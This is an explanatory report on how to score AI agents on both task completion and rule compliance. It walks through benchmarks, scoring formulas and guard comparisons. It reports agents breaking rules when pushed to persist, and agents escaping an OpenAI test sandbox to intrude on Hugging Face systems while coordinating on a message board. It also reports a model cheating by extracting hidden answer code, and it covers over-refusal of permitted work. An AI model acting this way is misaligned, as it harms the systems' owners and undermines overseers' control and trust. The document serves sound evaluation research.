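| Added difficulty | The agent must match every payment to a purchase order in another system, and it loses track | Count failed attempts on legitimate tasks with and without the rule |
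| Misjudgment | The agent won't re-send a returned payment because it thinks the override is always forbidden | Count false stops on legitimate tasks |

Suppose an agent completes 80 of 100 tasks without rules and 55 with them. Of the 25 lost tasks, 12 could not be completed without breaking a rule. The agent tried a permitted but harder route on 8 others and failed, and it refused 5 that were permitted. A better agent could complete those last 13 within the rules. Whoever wrote the rules presumably accepted the loss of the first 12.

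Only true conflict is unavoidable. It lowers task completion but not productive persistence, because an agent that has done the permitted part of the task has nothing left to work on. Misjudgment explains the losses on AgentBoundary's alarmingly worded tasks, at least for some models. It can also cause violations when an agent mistakes a forbidden action for an allowed one.

### Persistence when the goal requires a violation

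Unfinished-Bench tests what agents do when they can't fully meet a goal without breaking a rule. Lee and colleagues wrote 97 scenarios set in seven simulated organisations, including a retailer, a health system and a university. Each scenario has three versions. In the first, the rule is in an internal document. In the second, the user states the same rule in the request. The third, the legitimate version, has no rule. In the two versions with a rule, the agent can fully meet the goal only by changing something the rule protects, such as mailboxes under a legal hold. Code checks the logs and the final state for such a change.

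In the condition without persistence, the agent received only the task, and the run ended when the agent stopped. In the persistence condition, the agent was also told to see the task through and was re-prompted up to six times. Each re-prompt was labelled as automated so that the agent would not mistake it for the user's permission. This condition also kept the harness's standing instructions to continue until the task is complete, which were removed in the condition without persistence.

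Lee and colleagues tested 12 open models, which anyone can download and use, in 13,968 runs. The table shows five of them and the average of all 12. The last column shows how often the agent took the action when no rule forbade it.

| Model | Violations, rule in document (without → with persistence) | Violations, rule stated by user (without → with persistence) | Action taken with no rule (without persistence) |
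|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 64.9% → 89.7% | 12.9% → 15.5% | 79.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 66.0% → 80.9% | 1.5% → 12.4% | 93.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5.7% → 14.4% | 0.5% → 1.5% | 91.8% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3.1% → 1.5% | 0.0% → 1.0% | 89.7% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.5% → 1.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 94.3% |
| Average of 12 | 32.2% → 43.6% | 4.7% → 8.5% | 88.0% |

Persistence raised the violation rate in 21 of the 24 combinations of model and rule position, and 14 of the increases were statistically significant. The models split sharply into two groups, which the overall averages don't show. For rules in documents, the average violation rate rose from 61% to 80% in six models and from about 3% to 7% in the other six.

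GLM 5.3's results are evidence against premise 3. Persistence raised its median number of tool calls from 30 to 65, but the model broke a document rule in only 2 of 194 runs and never broke a user-stated one. It took the kinds of action these rules forbade in 94.3% of the runs with no rule, so a general reluctance to act doesn't explain why it broke so few. An agent can therefore keep trying without turning to forbidden actions, though the extra calls on a conflict task may have achieved nothing.

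Where the rule appeared made a larger difference than persistence did. On average, persistent agents broke user-stated rules in 8.5% of runs, while agents without added persistence broke the same rules in 32.2% of runs when the rules were in a document. With persistence, 98.3% of the document-rule violations came after the rule had appeared in a tool result. Much of the problem seems to be that the models gave too little weight to rules they had read, and developers might be able to change that without making agents less persistent.

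#### What set off the added violations

In 439 matched pairs of runs, the agent broke the rule only in the run with persistence. Half of these violations came before any re-prompt, when the agent had received only the opening instructions. Lee and colleagues conclude that re-prompts account for at most half of the added violations.

That conclusion probably understates the effect of re-prompts. Each model ran each task only once per condition, so some pairs differ by chance. The published rates imply that in 83 other pairs the agent broke the rule only in the run without persistence. Chance should produce a similar number of pairs in which the agent broke the rule only in the run with persistence. Those violations would all come before the first re-prompt, because a run without persistence ends there. Subtracting 83 from the 219 early violations leaves 136, or about 38% of the net increase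 of 356. Re-prompts would then account for more than half of the increase.

In a further test, the harness sent only the label marking the message as automated, with no instruction to continue. In 23 of 24 combinations, violations did not differ significantly from those in the condition without persistence. Getting another turn therefore seems to matter less than being told to finish, although this test used half as many tasks and could have missed small effects.

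A judge model also read 178 of the violations that occurred only with persistence. The agent cited the user's goal as a reason in 83% of them, claimed that an exception to the rule applied in 30%, and assumed that the tool would block anything improper in 20%. These stated reasons may not be the actual causes, but they suggest that misjudgment contributes to violations even when the conflict is real.

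#### The missing half of the comparison

In the no-rule runs, the six models with few document-rule violations took the permitted action 92% of the time on average, compared with 84% for the other six. Part of the gap comes from gpt-oss-20b, which often used no work tool. One sign of overcaution is that the 12 models took the permitted action only 67% of the time in the tasks about weakening security controls. They may have held back from loosening a control even with permission, or these tasks may have been harder.

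Lee and colleagues ran the no-rule versions only without persistence, so Unfinished-Bench measures how much persistence increases violations but not whether it helps agents finish more work. Running those versions with persistence would help, but their average is already 88%, so it could rise by at most 12 points. Longer and harder legitimate tasks would leave more room to measure a benefit.

The companion study, *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, found that persistence improved solution quality on optimisation problems but increased violations on three separate tasks that the agent could not complete within the rules. On those tasks, a similar persistence harness raised violations from 29.2% to 58.3% across four models, and from zero to 27.1% for one of them, a commercial model. Lee and colleagues also cite an OpenAI prompting guide that reports a gain of close to 20% on an internal coding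 test from a set of reminders, including one to keep going. Persistence clearly has benefits, but these results can't show how many more legitimate tasks agents complete for each added violation.

### Persistent agents and unsolved tasks at OpenAI

A real incident in July 2026 followed a similar pattern. During an internal security evaluation at OpenAI, agents left their isolated test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents that should have had no contact with one another had also been communicating on an improvised message board.

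In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI says that persistence is valuable but can amplify misalignment, meaning behaviour the developers did not intend. The agents rarely gave up on a task, and over time they often turned to forbidden methods. Of the evaluation's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model. These made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

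This fits the true-conflict explanation, although a task that nobody has solved may still be solvable. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) broadly supports this explanation. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and analysed about 1,300 transcripts. It found that the agents that looked for a way to cheat had usually received an impossible task by mistake. Roughly 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI launched used the message board.

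METR did not confirm the 22% and 93% figures. It had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and its investigation did not include checking the report's claims. The two accounts aren't fully independent, because OpenAI supplied METR's data and drew on METR's findings for its report.

OpenAI also found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the message board. Longer runs could explain this even if the agents stayed equally careful throughout. An agent with a constant 0.1% chance of crossing a boundary at each step would cross at least one in about 10% of 100-step runs and 39% of 500-step runs. To tell whether long runs make an agent less careful, an evaluator would need the chance of a violation at each step.

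Training was also a cause, alongside persistence. OpenAI reports that training had sometimes rewarded the models for getting around missing tools in unintended ways, and that this became more common during one of the training runs behind the main model. This weakens premise 3 as a general claim, because what an agent tries when stuck depends partly on what worked in training.

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the harness and instructions used in OpenAI's products. But OpenAI doesn't report how often the model completed its tasks in those runs. The instructions might have stopped agents from leaving the permitted environment while they worked just as hard inside it, or they might have made agents give up early on everything. The solve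 rate on the 700 tasks that some model has solved would help distinguish these two explanations. On the other 198, stopping earlier would lose few correct answers, since no model has produced one.

### Rules that make permitted work harder

A rule can lower completion even when the agent could finish the task without breaking it. Potham (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Adherence to Hierarchical Safety Principles*, tested this in a small grid world where the agent must reach a green square. The three rules were never to step on red tiles, never to pick up a blue key, and always to pick up a yellow ball before opening a door. Each rule had two layouts where the agent had to break the rule to reach the square and two where it didn't. Six models attempted every layout ten times with the rule and ten times without it, for 1,440 runs.

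In one layout, red tiles blocked the direct path but left a simple detour. Average success fell from 80% without the rule to 14% with it (about 48 and 8 of 60 runs). Across all layouts with a route that obeyed the rules, Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking's average success fell from over 80% to 20%. It still kept the rules in 97% of all runs where they applied, which suggests that following a rule and planning around it are separate skills.

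Potham attributes the loss to the added difficulty of planning under a constraint, but the experiment does not isolate that cause. The agents could end a run if they decided that the task was impossible, so some may instead have wrongly concluded that the rule left no route. Some of the loss also came without any gain in adherence. Gemini 2.0 Flash stepped on red in every run with the red-tile rule, including all ten with the simple detour. Unless Potham counted only compliant runs as successes, at least two of those ten runs must also have failed, because all six models together succeeded only about eight times.

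The experiment also contains a counterexample to premise 2. In a layout where the blue key was only a distraction, agents with the rule took fewer unnecessary steps in their successful runs, apparently because the rule kept them from going after the key.

A model could also appear to follow a rule because it lacks the ability to break it. Llama 4 Scout kept the blue-key rule in 95% of runs and the more capable Llama 4 Maverick in 30%, but Potham found that Scout often failed to pick things up. The grid world experiment used ten runs per condition and models from 2025, so it is better evidence that the added difficulty exists than of how large it is in current agents.

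Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026), in *Constraint Decay*, found a similar loss in more realistic work. They had coding agents write the server side of web applications, in 80 tasks that started from scratch and 20 that added a feature to existing code. They kept the required behaviour the same while adding structural requirements, such as a particular architecture, database or library for accessing the database. Tests checked the program's behaviour, and separate software checked its structure.

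The more capable combinations of model and harness lost an average of 30 percentage points in the share of behavioural checks passed between the loosest specification and the fullest. Some weaker ones fell almost to zero. The most common causes were faults in data-handling code, such as badly formed database queries. This suggests that the agents had limited skill with the required components, rather than that they refused or gave up.

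A rule such as "do not use the override" only removes an option, whereas a requirement to use a certain database also gives the agent more to build. The 30-point loss therefore shouldn't be read as the usual effect of a prohibition. But it does show that an evaluator can't attribute every completion lost under a rule to caution, and that training an agent to be bolder might not reduce such losses.

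### Safer models that complete more

If adherence always cost completion, the safest models should complete the least. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* they completed more. Each of 12 models went through 224 short workplace episodes in which a simulated outsider pressed it to overstep its authority. One judge model decided whether the agent had behaved unsafely. Another, which did not see that verdict, decided whether the agent had completed the task at least partly and whether it had over-refused. Here are four of the models:

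| Model | Unsafe episodes | Task fully or partly completed | Over-refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.9% | 53.6% | 17.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 16.1% | 62.5% | 8.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 63.8% | 26.3% | 2.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 92.9% | 16.5% | 1.8% |

Across all 12 models, those with fewer unsafe episodes tended strongly to complete more work (Spearman rank correlation of −0.853, on a scale from −1 to 1). They did so even though they also tended to refuse more permitted work, with the published rates giving a rank correlation of about −0.87 between unsafe episodes and over-refusals.

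Both can be true because over-refusal caused only a small part of the failures. Llama-3.3-70B over-refused in 1.8% of episodes but failed to make even partial progress in 83.5%. In many scenarios, the unsafe action may also have replaced the requested work. For instance, an agent that had to review a building permit gave it final approval while an inspection was still pending. If so, part of the correlation comes from how the scenarios define the task. The completion judgments are also fairly uncertain, since two people rating the same run agreed exactly on task progress only 75.6% of the time.

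Even a perfect correlation across models would not show what happens when a developer makes one model more careful. Models differ in general ability, and a more able model may be better both at finishing tasks and at recognising limits. The invented figures below, in which each model receives the same additional safety instruction, show how these differences can hide a trade-off.

| Model | Violations, before → after | Legitimate tasks completed, before → after |
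|---|---|---|
| Weak | 60% → 50% | 30% → 20% |
| Middling | 40% → 30% | 50% → 40% |
| Strong | 20% → 10% | 70% → 60% |

Both before and after the instruction, the models with fewer violations complete more, and the rank correlation between violations and completion is exactly −1. Yet the instruction lowers every model's completion by 10 points. The weak correlation in AgentBoundary therefore doesn't show that an intervention would be harmless. The reverse can also happen, with a trade-off that appears across models but not when an intervention is applied to one of them. An evaluator has to change one thing in one model and measure both violations and legitimate completion before and after.

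*ForesightSafety-SAGE* comes close to doing this. Every model ran every scenario with two prompts, one saying that it was trusted to operate independently and one warning that actions outside its normal duties were strictly prohibited. Most models behaved unsafely less often with the warning. Neither prompt is neutral, so part of the difference may come from the trusting prompt making agents bolder. Each model's 224 episodes were split equally between the prompts, but the published completion and over-refusal rates combine them, so the warning's effect on either rate is unknown.

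## Single scores that combine completion and compliance

People who rank agents or choose which one to deploy usually want a single score that combines the completion and compliance rates. There are several ways to combine them, and they can rank the same agents in different orders.

Suppose three agents each attempt 100 legitimate tasks and 100 conflict tasks. For simplicity, assume that no agent breaks a rule on a legitimate task, and that on a conflict task an agent either breaks a rule or stops properly and reports why. In the table, "average" and "product" combine the completion rate on legitimate tasks with the adherence rate on conflict tasks.

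| Agent | Legitimate tasks completed | Violations on conflict tasks | Average | Product | Completion under policy | Within a 5% violation limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 90 | 50 | 70% | 45% | 45% | No |
| Moderate | 80 | 10 | 85% | 72% | 40% | No |
| Cautious | 40 | 1 | 69.5% | 39.6% | 20% | Yes |

The moderate agent ranks first on both the average and the product. The bold agent ranks first on completion under policy, although it broke a rule in half of the conflict tasks. Only the cautious agent meets the 5% limit, and it left 60 of the 100 legitimate tasks unfinished.

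### Completion under policy

Levy and colleagues define completion under policy as

CuP = (1/T) Σ Cₜ · 1[Vₜ = 0]

where T is the number of tasks, Cₜ is 1 if the agent passed every success check on task t and 0 otherwise, and Vₜ is the number of violations. The bracket is worth 1 if there were no violations and 0 if there were any. *SafePred* (2026) uses the same formula under the name "Success under Policy" and reports it beside separate rates for success and compliance.

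On a conflict task, an agent can't meet the full goal without a violation, so Cₜ and the bracket can't both be 1. All three agents therefore score zero on all 100 conflict tasks, and the bold agent's 50 violations don't lower its score. An evaluator can avoid this by counting a proper stop as success on a conflict task. The three scores then become 70%, 85% and 69.5%, the same as the averages.

#### Why a zero is ambiguous

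Even on legitimate tasks, completion under policy doesn't distinguish a violation from a harmless failure, because both score zero. An agent that completes 40 of 100 tasks and fails the rest without breaking a rule scores 40%, the same as an agent that completes all 100 but breaks a rule in 60. The first agent needs more skill or persistence, but the second may be too dangerous to use.

Two benchmarks for robots avoid this by keeping the outcomes apart. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) sorts every run into safe success, unsafe success, safe failure or unsafe failure. *SafeStage* (2026) splits the success rate into its safe and unsafe parts. An evaluator who has the completion rate (CR), the violation rate (VR) and CuP can calculate all four outcomes:

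- safe success = CuP
- unsafe success = CR − CuP
- unsafe failure = VR − (CR − CuP)
- safe failure = 1 − VR − CuP

*AeroCopilotBench* (2026), which tests agents on aircraft emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit, reports the last of these separately as "safe-but-incomplete".

Safe failures can account for nearly all of a low score. In *HarmonyGuard*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran an agent without any added defence on the tasks from Levy and colleagues that test whether agents stay within authorised areas. The agent completed only 6.3% of the tasks while complying with policy, but it complied with policy in 95.6% of them. At least 89% of the tasks were therefore safe failures, and the agent's main problem was its inability to complete the tasks.

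Failures may often be unsafe, though. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) tested customer-service agents and had a judge model check their conversations against written requirements. The judge found a breach in 9.9% of the passing runs it examined (12 of 121) and in 65.5% of the failing ones. These figures may overstate the number of forbidden actions, because some breaches were omissions, such as not verifying a detail, and nobody compared the judge's verdicts with human ones.

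The same study shows that a combined score misses whatever its component scores miss. On the airline and telecom tasks, the official score missed violations that never changed a record, such as promising a customer something forbidden. Comparing the final database with the correct one also gives full marks to an agent that does nothing on tasks where it should refuse. The study therefore reports a separate pass rate for tasks whose correct solution changes a record.

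#### Reading the gap

Levy and colleagues tested three web agents on 375 tasks with 3,057 attached policies. On average, the agents completed 24.3% of the tasks but only 15.0% without violating a policy, so about 38% of the completed tasks involved at least one violation. The weakest agent, WebVoyager, completed 12.8% of the tasks and 10.3% without a violation, so about 20% of its completed tasks involved one. They attribute this small gap to WebVoyager seldom reaching the states where policies apply, not to safer behaviour.

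The gap is the share of tasks that the agent completed while breaking policy, so a large gap means the agent is effective but unsafe. *SkillHarness* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, defines completion under policy (CuP) in the usual way but interprets a large gap as a sign that the agent is "safe but ineffective". It also takes a small gap with a low CuP as a sign of frequent violations, when it means that the agent completed few tasks, with or without violations.

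The number of rules also affects the score. Completion under policy fell from 18.2% on tasks with one active policy to 7.1% on tasks with five or more, while raw completion hardly changed. Levy and colleagues conclude that current agents handle several constraints at once poorly. That may be true, but the score would fall even if agents followed each rule just as reliably when there were more of them. An agent with an independent 90% chance of keeping each rule would keep all five rules 59% of the time. Two benchmarks with different numbers of rules per task can therefore give the same agent very different scores.

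#### Partial credit

The partial form, pCuP, replaces Cₜ with a value that is 1 if the agent passed any of the task's success checks. In the original payment batch, an agent that sends nine payments and reports the tenth gets zero under the strict form. If each payment has its own check, pCuP gives that agent full credit, but it also gives full credit to an agent that sends one payment and gives up, as long as neither breaks a rule. pCuP is therefore a poor measure of persistence on long tasks, unless the evaluator replaces the yes-or-no value with the share of the permitted work completed.

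### Scores based on matched tasks

Liu and colleagues score AgentAbstain by the share of matched pairs that the agent handles correctly on both sides:

Paired accuracy = (1/N) Σ Aᵢ · Bᵢ

where N is the number of pairs, Aᵢ is 1 if the agent completed the clear version of task i, and Bᵢ is 1 if it stopped correctly on the obstructed version.

Paired accuracy differs from the product of the two average rates. Suppose an agent faces 100 pairs, acts on both versions in 50 of them and stops on both in the other 50. It gets 50% of the clear tasks and 50% of the obstructed tasks right, so the product is 25%. But it never gets both versions of a pair right, so its paired accuracy is zero. The product doesn't reveal that this agent responds to the topic of a task and ignores whether the action is permitted.

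If a and b are the two average rates, paired accuracy lies between a + b − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of a and b. It equals the product ab only if success on one version is unrelated to success on the other. If the legitimate and conflict tasks in the running example formed 100 pairs, the moderate agent's 20 failures and 10 violations might all fall in different pairs, leaving 70 pairs correct. If every violation fell in a pair where the agent also failed the legitimate task, 80 pairs would be correct. The product, 72%, is between these two results.

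In AgentAbstain, the correlation between the two successes was slightly negative, averaging −0.10 across the 17 models. With that correlation, the moderate agent's paired accuracy would be about 71%, so the product of its two success rates would be a good approximation. But an evaluator can't know the correlation in advance, and a benchmark that has pairs can count how many the agent gets fully right.

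Paired accuracy doesn't show which kind of error an agent makes, which could matter to a company choosing between agents. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 are nearly tied on it, but Gemini completed more of the clear tasks (90.5% against 76.5%) and handled fewer of the obstructed ones correctly (65.4% against 79.0%).

*EpiSEM-Bench* (2026) makes the match stricter. It has 300 pairs of safe and unsafe tasks and withholds pieces of evidence that the agent needs. One of its scores gives credit only if the agent handles both tasks correctly while the same evidence is missing. The score averages these results within each task and then across tasks, so a task with many possible gaps in its evidence doesn't count more than a task with one.

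#### TACT-Bench's combined score

Some scenarios have one hostile task and several legitimate counterparts. For these, Hashemi Rad and colleagues propose paired selective trustworthiness:

PST = (1/|S|) Σ rₛ · cₛ

where S is the set of hostile tasks, rₛ is 1 if the agent handled task s safely and explicitly refused the forbidden request, and cₛ is the share of the matched honest requests that it completed. An agent that refuses the manipulator and completes two of three matched requests gets 0.67 for that scenario. As with paired accuracy, the multiplication takes place within each scenario, before averaging.

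PST can show a loss that the failure rate does not. Hashemi Rad and colleagues added two guards to their agents. Tool-Guard applies fixed rules, and Policy-Guard uses a language model to check each proposed change. On hostile tasks, Tool-Guard lowered the headline failure rate by 8.35 points on average, and Policy-Guard by 9.41. But Tool-Guard raised PST by 8.56 points, while Policy-Guard raised it by only 2.03.

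For Claude Opus 4.8, Policy-Guard raised the safe-refusal rate from 71.14% to 74.66% but lowered PST from 66.44% to 63.70%. Dividing PST by the safe-refusal rate gives the average success on honest requests in scenarios where the agent refused the manipulator. This average fell from about 93% to 85%, so the guard seems to have interfered with legitimate work.

PST alone wouldn't have shown where the loss came from. An agent can score 50% by resisting every manipulator and completing half of the honest requests, or by completing all the honest requests and resisting half of the manipulators. PST also gives no credit to an agent that holds back without explicitly refusing, even if no harm results.

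### Completion within a violation limit

Another approach is to set the highest acceptable violation rate and choose the agent that completes the most within it. This comes from constrained reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The constrained form adds a separate count of costs, such as collisions, and looks for the behaviour π that solves

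maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

where J_r is the average reward, J_c is the average cost and d is the limit. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trace the framework to Altman's work of 1999 on constrained Markov decision processes. Their paper accompanied a set of simulated environments in which robots must reach goals, press buttons or push boxes without running into hazards.

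OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of those environments, explains the reasoning with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the developer sets the fine in advance and the trips pay well enough, the car may learn to drive recklessly and pay the fines. In the constrained version, the developer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and training raises the fine until the car meets that rate. Ray and colleagues add that nobody can work out the right fine before training. If it is too small, the system learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the system may learn nothing.

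They use two rules to compare trained systems:

1. Every system that exceeds the limit ranks below every system that meets it.
2. Among systems that meet the limit, one beats another if it is better on reward or on the rate of costs during training, and no worse on the other.

The second rule, the dominance relation, can leave two systems unranked. When Ray and colleagues average over several environments, they count only the cost above the limit in each one. A system therefore can't make up for exceeding the limit in one environment by staying well below it in another, as it could with an ordinary average.

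They argue for a limit because safety requirements usually have a point beyond which further reductions don't make a system meaningfully safer. This is plausible for a robot that brushes against a vase, but less so for unauthorised payments, where a company would probably care about the difference between 4% and 1%.

#### Problems with a limit

The first rule ranks an agent with a 5.1% violation rate below one with a 4.9% rate, no matter how much more work the first agent completes. It even ranks that agent below one that does nothing. An evaluator can keep the idle agent from ranking higher by also setting a minimum completion rate.

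The result also depends on which tasks are used to calculate the violation rate. The moderate agent broke a rule in 10% of the conflict tasks but in only 5% of all 200 tasks. With a 5% limit on all tasks, it would qualify and beat the cautious agent because it completes twice as many legitimate tasks. If only one task in 100 were a conflict, even the bold agent would have an overall violation rate of 0.5% and would come first.

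A test of 100 conflict tasks is also too small to enforce a 5% limit reliably. With 1 violation in 100, the 95% confidence interval for the cautious agent's true rate is almost zero to about 5.4%. With 10 violations, the interval for the moderate agent is about 4.9% to 17.6%. Both intervals include the 5% limit.

### Expected cost

Choosing a limit implicitly sets a price on violations. In the example, choosing the cautious agent over the moderate one means giving up 40 completed tasks to avoid 9 violations, or about 4.4 tasks per violation. The expected-cost method states the price openly:

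Cost per task = (1 − q) · f + q · v · w

Here q is the share of tasks that are conflicts, f is the failure rate on legitimate tasks, v is the violation rate on conflict tasks, and w is the cost of a violation measured in failed legitimate tasks. If w is 10, a violation is as bad as ten failures. The agent with the lowest cost depends on both q and w:

| Share of conflict tasks | Bold agent is best if w is | Moderate agent is best if w is | Cautious agent is best if w is |
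|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | below 0.25 | 0.25 to 4.4 | above 4.4 |
| 1 in 10 | below 2.25 | 2.25 to 40 | above 40 |
| 1 in 100 | below about 25 | about 25 to 440 | above 440 |

Suppose a failed payment costs the finance department £10 in staff time and a violation costs £2,000 on average, so w is 200. If one task in ten is a conflict, the department should choose the cautious agent. If only one in 100 is a conflict, it should choose the moderate agent, because the cautious agent's 60 failures per 100 legitimate tasks cost more than the violations it avoids.

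Benchmarks often contain far more conflicts than ordinary work does, so an unweighted average can mislead even when its two components are accurate. If the evaluator weights the average by how often each type of task occurs, the bold agent ranks first whenever fewer than one task in five is a conflict. Weighting by frequency without penalizing violations more heavily than incomplete tasks is risky, because a forbidden payment then counts no more against an agent than an unfinished one.

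The same calculation separates the two models that tied on AgentAbstain. If half of all tasks are obstructed, Gemini 3.1 Pro does better when an error on an obstructed task is weighted at less than about 1.03 times a failure on a clear task, and Claude Opus 4.7 does better above that weight. If one task in ten is obstructed, the threshold rises to about 9.3. The calculation weights all errors on obstructed tasks equally, although some were silent halts that did no damage.

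Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, apply a similar formula to harnesses, comparing each one with a minimal version:

NV = V · ΔP + L · ΔF − ΔC

NV is the net value added, V is the value of a correct result, ΔP is the increase in the chance of one, L is the loss from wrongly accepting an incorrect result, ΔF is the reduction in the chance of that happening, and ΔC is the added running cost. When ΔF is positive, setting NV to zero gives the loss at which the harness breaks even:

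L* = (ΔC − V · ΔP) / ΔF

In the paper's tests on customer-service tasks, when L was low, giving the agent a plan helped more than checking the result at the end. When L was high, checking helped more.

Their formula counts a result as correct even if the checker withholds it, which happened to 16 of 92 correct results in the retail test. The customer might not benefit from those results, so the formula may overstate the checker's value. An evaluator who adapts the formula to constraints should subtract the permitted work that a guard blocks.

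Expected cost also hides the uncertainty in the prices it uses. A single value of w averages over violations of very different severity, and people may disagree about it by a factor of ten or more. The company may also have no right to put a price on breaking some rules, such as legal duties. In those cases, it could apply a limit first and then use expected cost to choose among the agents that meet it. When the price is only uncertain, a table of thresholds is more useful than one total because readers can see whether their disagreement about the price would change the choice of agent.

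### Success in every run

All of these scores can hide inconsistency between runs. Levy and colleagues count a task as a success if any of three attempts succeeds. They also report a stricter score, all-pass@k, for the share of tasks on which every one of k attempts succeeds. *AeroCopilotBench* calculates the equivalent for three attempts as

(1/N) Σᵢ sᵢ₁ · sᵢ₂ · sᵢ₃

where each s is 1 only if the agent met every goal on that attempt without breaking a safety constraint. One bad attempt therefore reduces the task's score to zero.

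The two methods give very different results. AgentWorkflowMemory, another of the web agents that Levy and colleagues tested, scored 20% for completion under policy when one success in three attempts was enough, but 5.0% when all three had to succeed and comply. The researchers also describe running the whole suite once per agent, so it is unclear how many attempts the figures cover.

Levy and colleagues attribute the low all-pass scores to small failure rates that compound over repeated attempts, but that can't be the whole explanation. If the agent had the same chance of success on every task, a 20% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts would imply a 7.2% chance per attempt and only a 0.04% chance of succeeding all three times. The reported all-pass rate is 5.0%, so the agent must be fairly dependable on some tasks and almost always fail on many others.

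Counting the best of several attempts is especially misleading for violations, because a compliant attempt doesn't undo a forbidden payment made in an earlier one. An evaluator should record a violation on a conflict task if the agent breaks a constraint in any attempt. Over three attempts, the moderate agent might break a rule on the same 10 tasks each time. If it had an independent 10% chance of breaking a rule in each attempt at every task, about 27 of the 100 tasks would have at least one violation. The first pattern suggests specific gaps that a developer could fix. With the second, a single clean run on a task is little help in predicting the next one.

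### METR's three scores for one model

How an evaluator treats runs that violate constraints can matter more than any other choice in the analysis. METR (2026) encountered this in June 2026, when it tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

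GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one case, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness. It calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | Closest equivalent | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
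|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | Completion under policy | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | Completion among compliant runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Raw completion | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same evaluation. METR did not consider any of them a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. The estimate of over 270 hours is far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks. The middle estimate is so uncertain because discarding the cheating runs left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

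Discarding violating runs can also reward the agents that violate most. In the running example, it would remove 50 of the bold agent's runs, 10 of the moderate agent's and 1 of the cautious agent's. If proper stops count as successes, the agents' scores on the remaining runs are about 93%, 89% and 70%. The bold agent moves into first place because its violations no longer count against it.

Counting cheating as failure is a better way to measure how much work a model completes within the rules. But it may underestimate what the model can do, because a model that took a forbidden shortcut might have been able to solve the task properly. An evaluator could check this by closing the loophole and running the same tasks again.

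## Pareto comparisons of interventions

People who disagree about the right violation limit, or about how heavily to weight a violation, may choose different agents from the same results. A Pareto comparison doesn't require a limit or a weight. It rules out an option only when another is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one, so nobody should choose the excluded option, however much or little they care about violations.

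### Dominance and the frontier

An operating point is one setting of an intervention, written as a pair of scores such as adherence on conflict tasks and completion on legitimate tasks. If point A scores (a₁, a₂) and point B scores (b₁, b₂), A dominates B when

a₁ ≥ b₁ and a₂ ≥ b₂, with at least one of the two strictly greater.

The Pareto frontier is the set of tested points that no other tested point dominates. In the running example, the bold agent is at (50%, 90%), the moderate one at (90%, 80%) and the cautious one at (99%, 40%). All three are on the frontier, since each beats each of the others on one score. A fourth agent at (85%, 70%) would not be on it, because the moderate agent dominates it. Neither GPT-5.5 nor DeepSeek-V4-Pro dominates the other on FeasiGen's StableToolBench tasks.

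The ends of a Pareto frontier are easy to reach. For example, an agent that refuses every task adheres perfectly to its constraints, so only another agent with perfect adherence can dominate it. A place on the frontier is therefore weak evidence that a method is good. If the scores are accurate, though, there is good reason to drop a method that is dominated.

### One point or a whole curve

Many guards score how dangerous an action looks and block it if the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces the miss rate (the share of forbidden actions the guard lets through) and raises the false-block rate (the share of permitted actions it stops). Plotting the two rates across all thresholds gives a curve, and a published result is often a single point on it.

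If one guard misses 10% of forbidden actions and blocks 24% of permitted ones, and another misses 30% and blocks 7%, neither dominates. A single guard could produce both results at different thresholds if its scores for permitted and forbidden actions follow two bell curves of equal width, with centres two standard deviations apart. But the first guard could also be better at every threshold, and testing each guard at only one threshold isn't enough to tell which is true.

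*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares seven guards on recorded agent runs from ASSE-Security, a benchmark that covers data leaks, misused credentials and unauthorised access. The table shows five of them. The last column gives d′, calculated with the formula used earlier for AgentAbstain. It measures how well a guard separates safe runs from unsafe ones if the bell-curve assumption holds.

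| Guard | Unsafe runs flagged | Safe runs flagged | d′ (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG-1.5 | 37.0% | 0.9% | 2.03 |
| Llama-Guard-4-12B | 42.7% | 1.2% | 2.07 |
| DreamGuard | 77.2% | 9.8% | 2.04 |
| PolicyGuard | 85.1% | 32.5% | 1.49 |
| TRACES | 72.8% | 36.1% | 0.96 |

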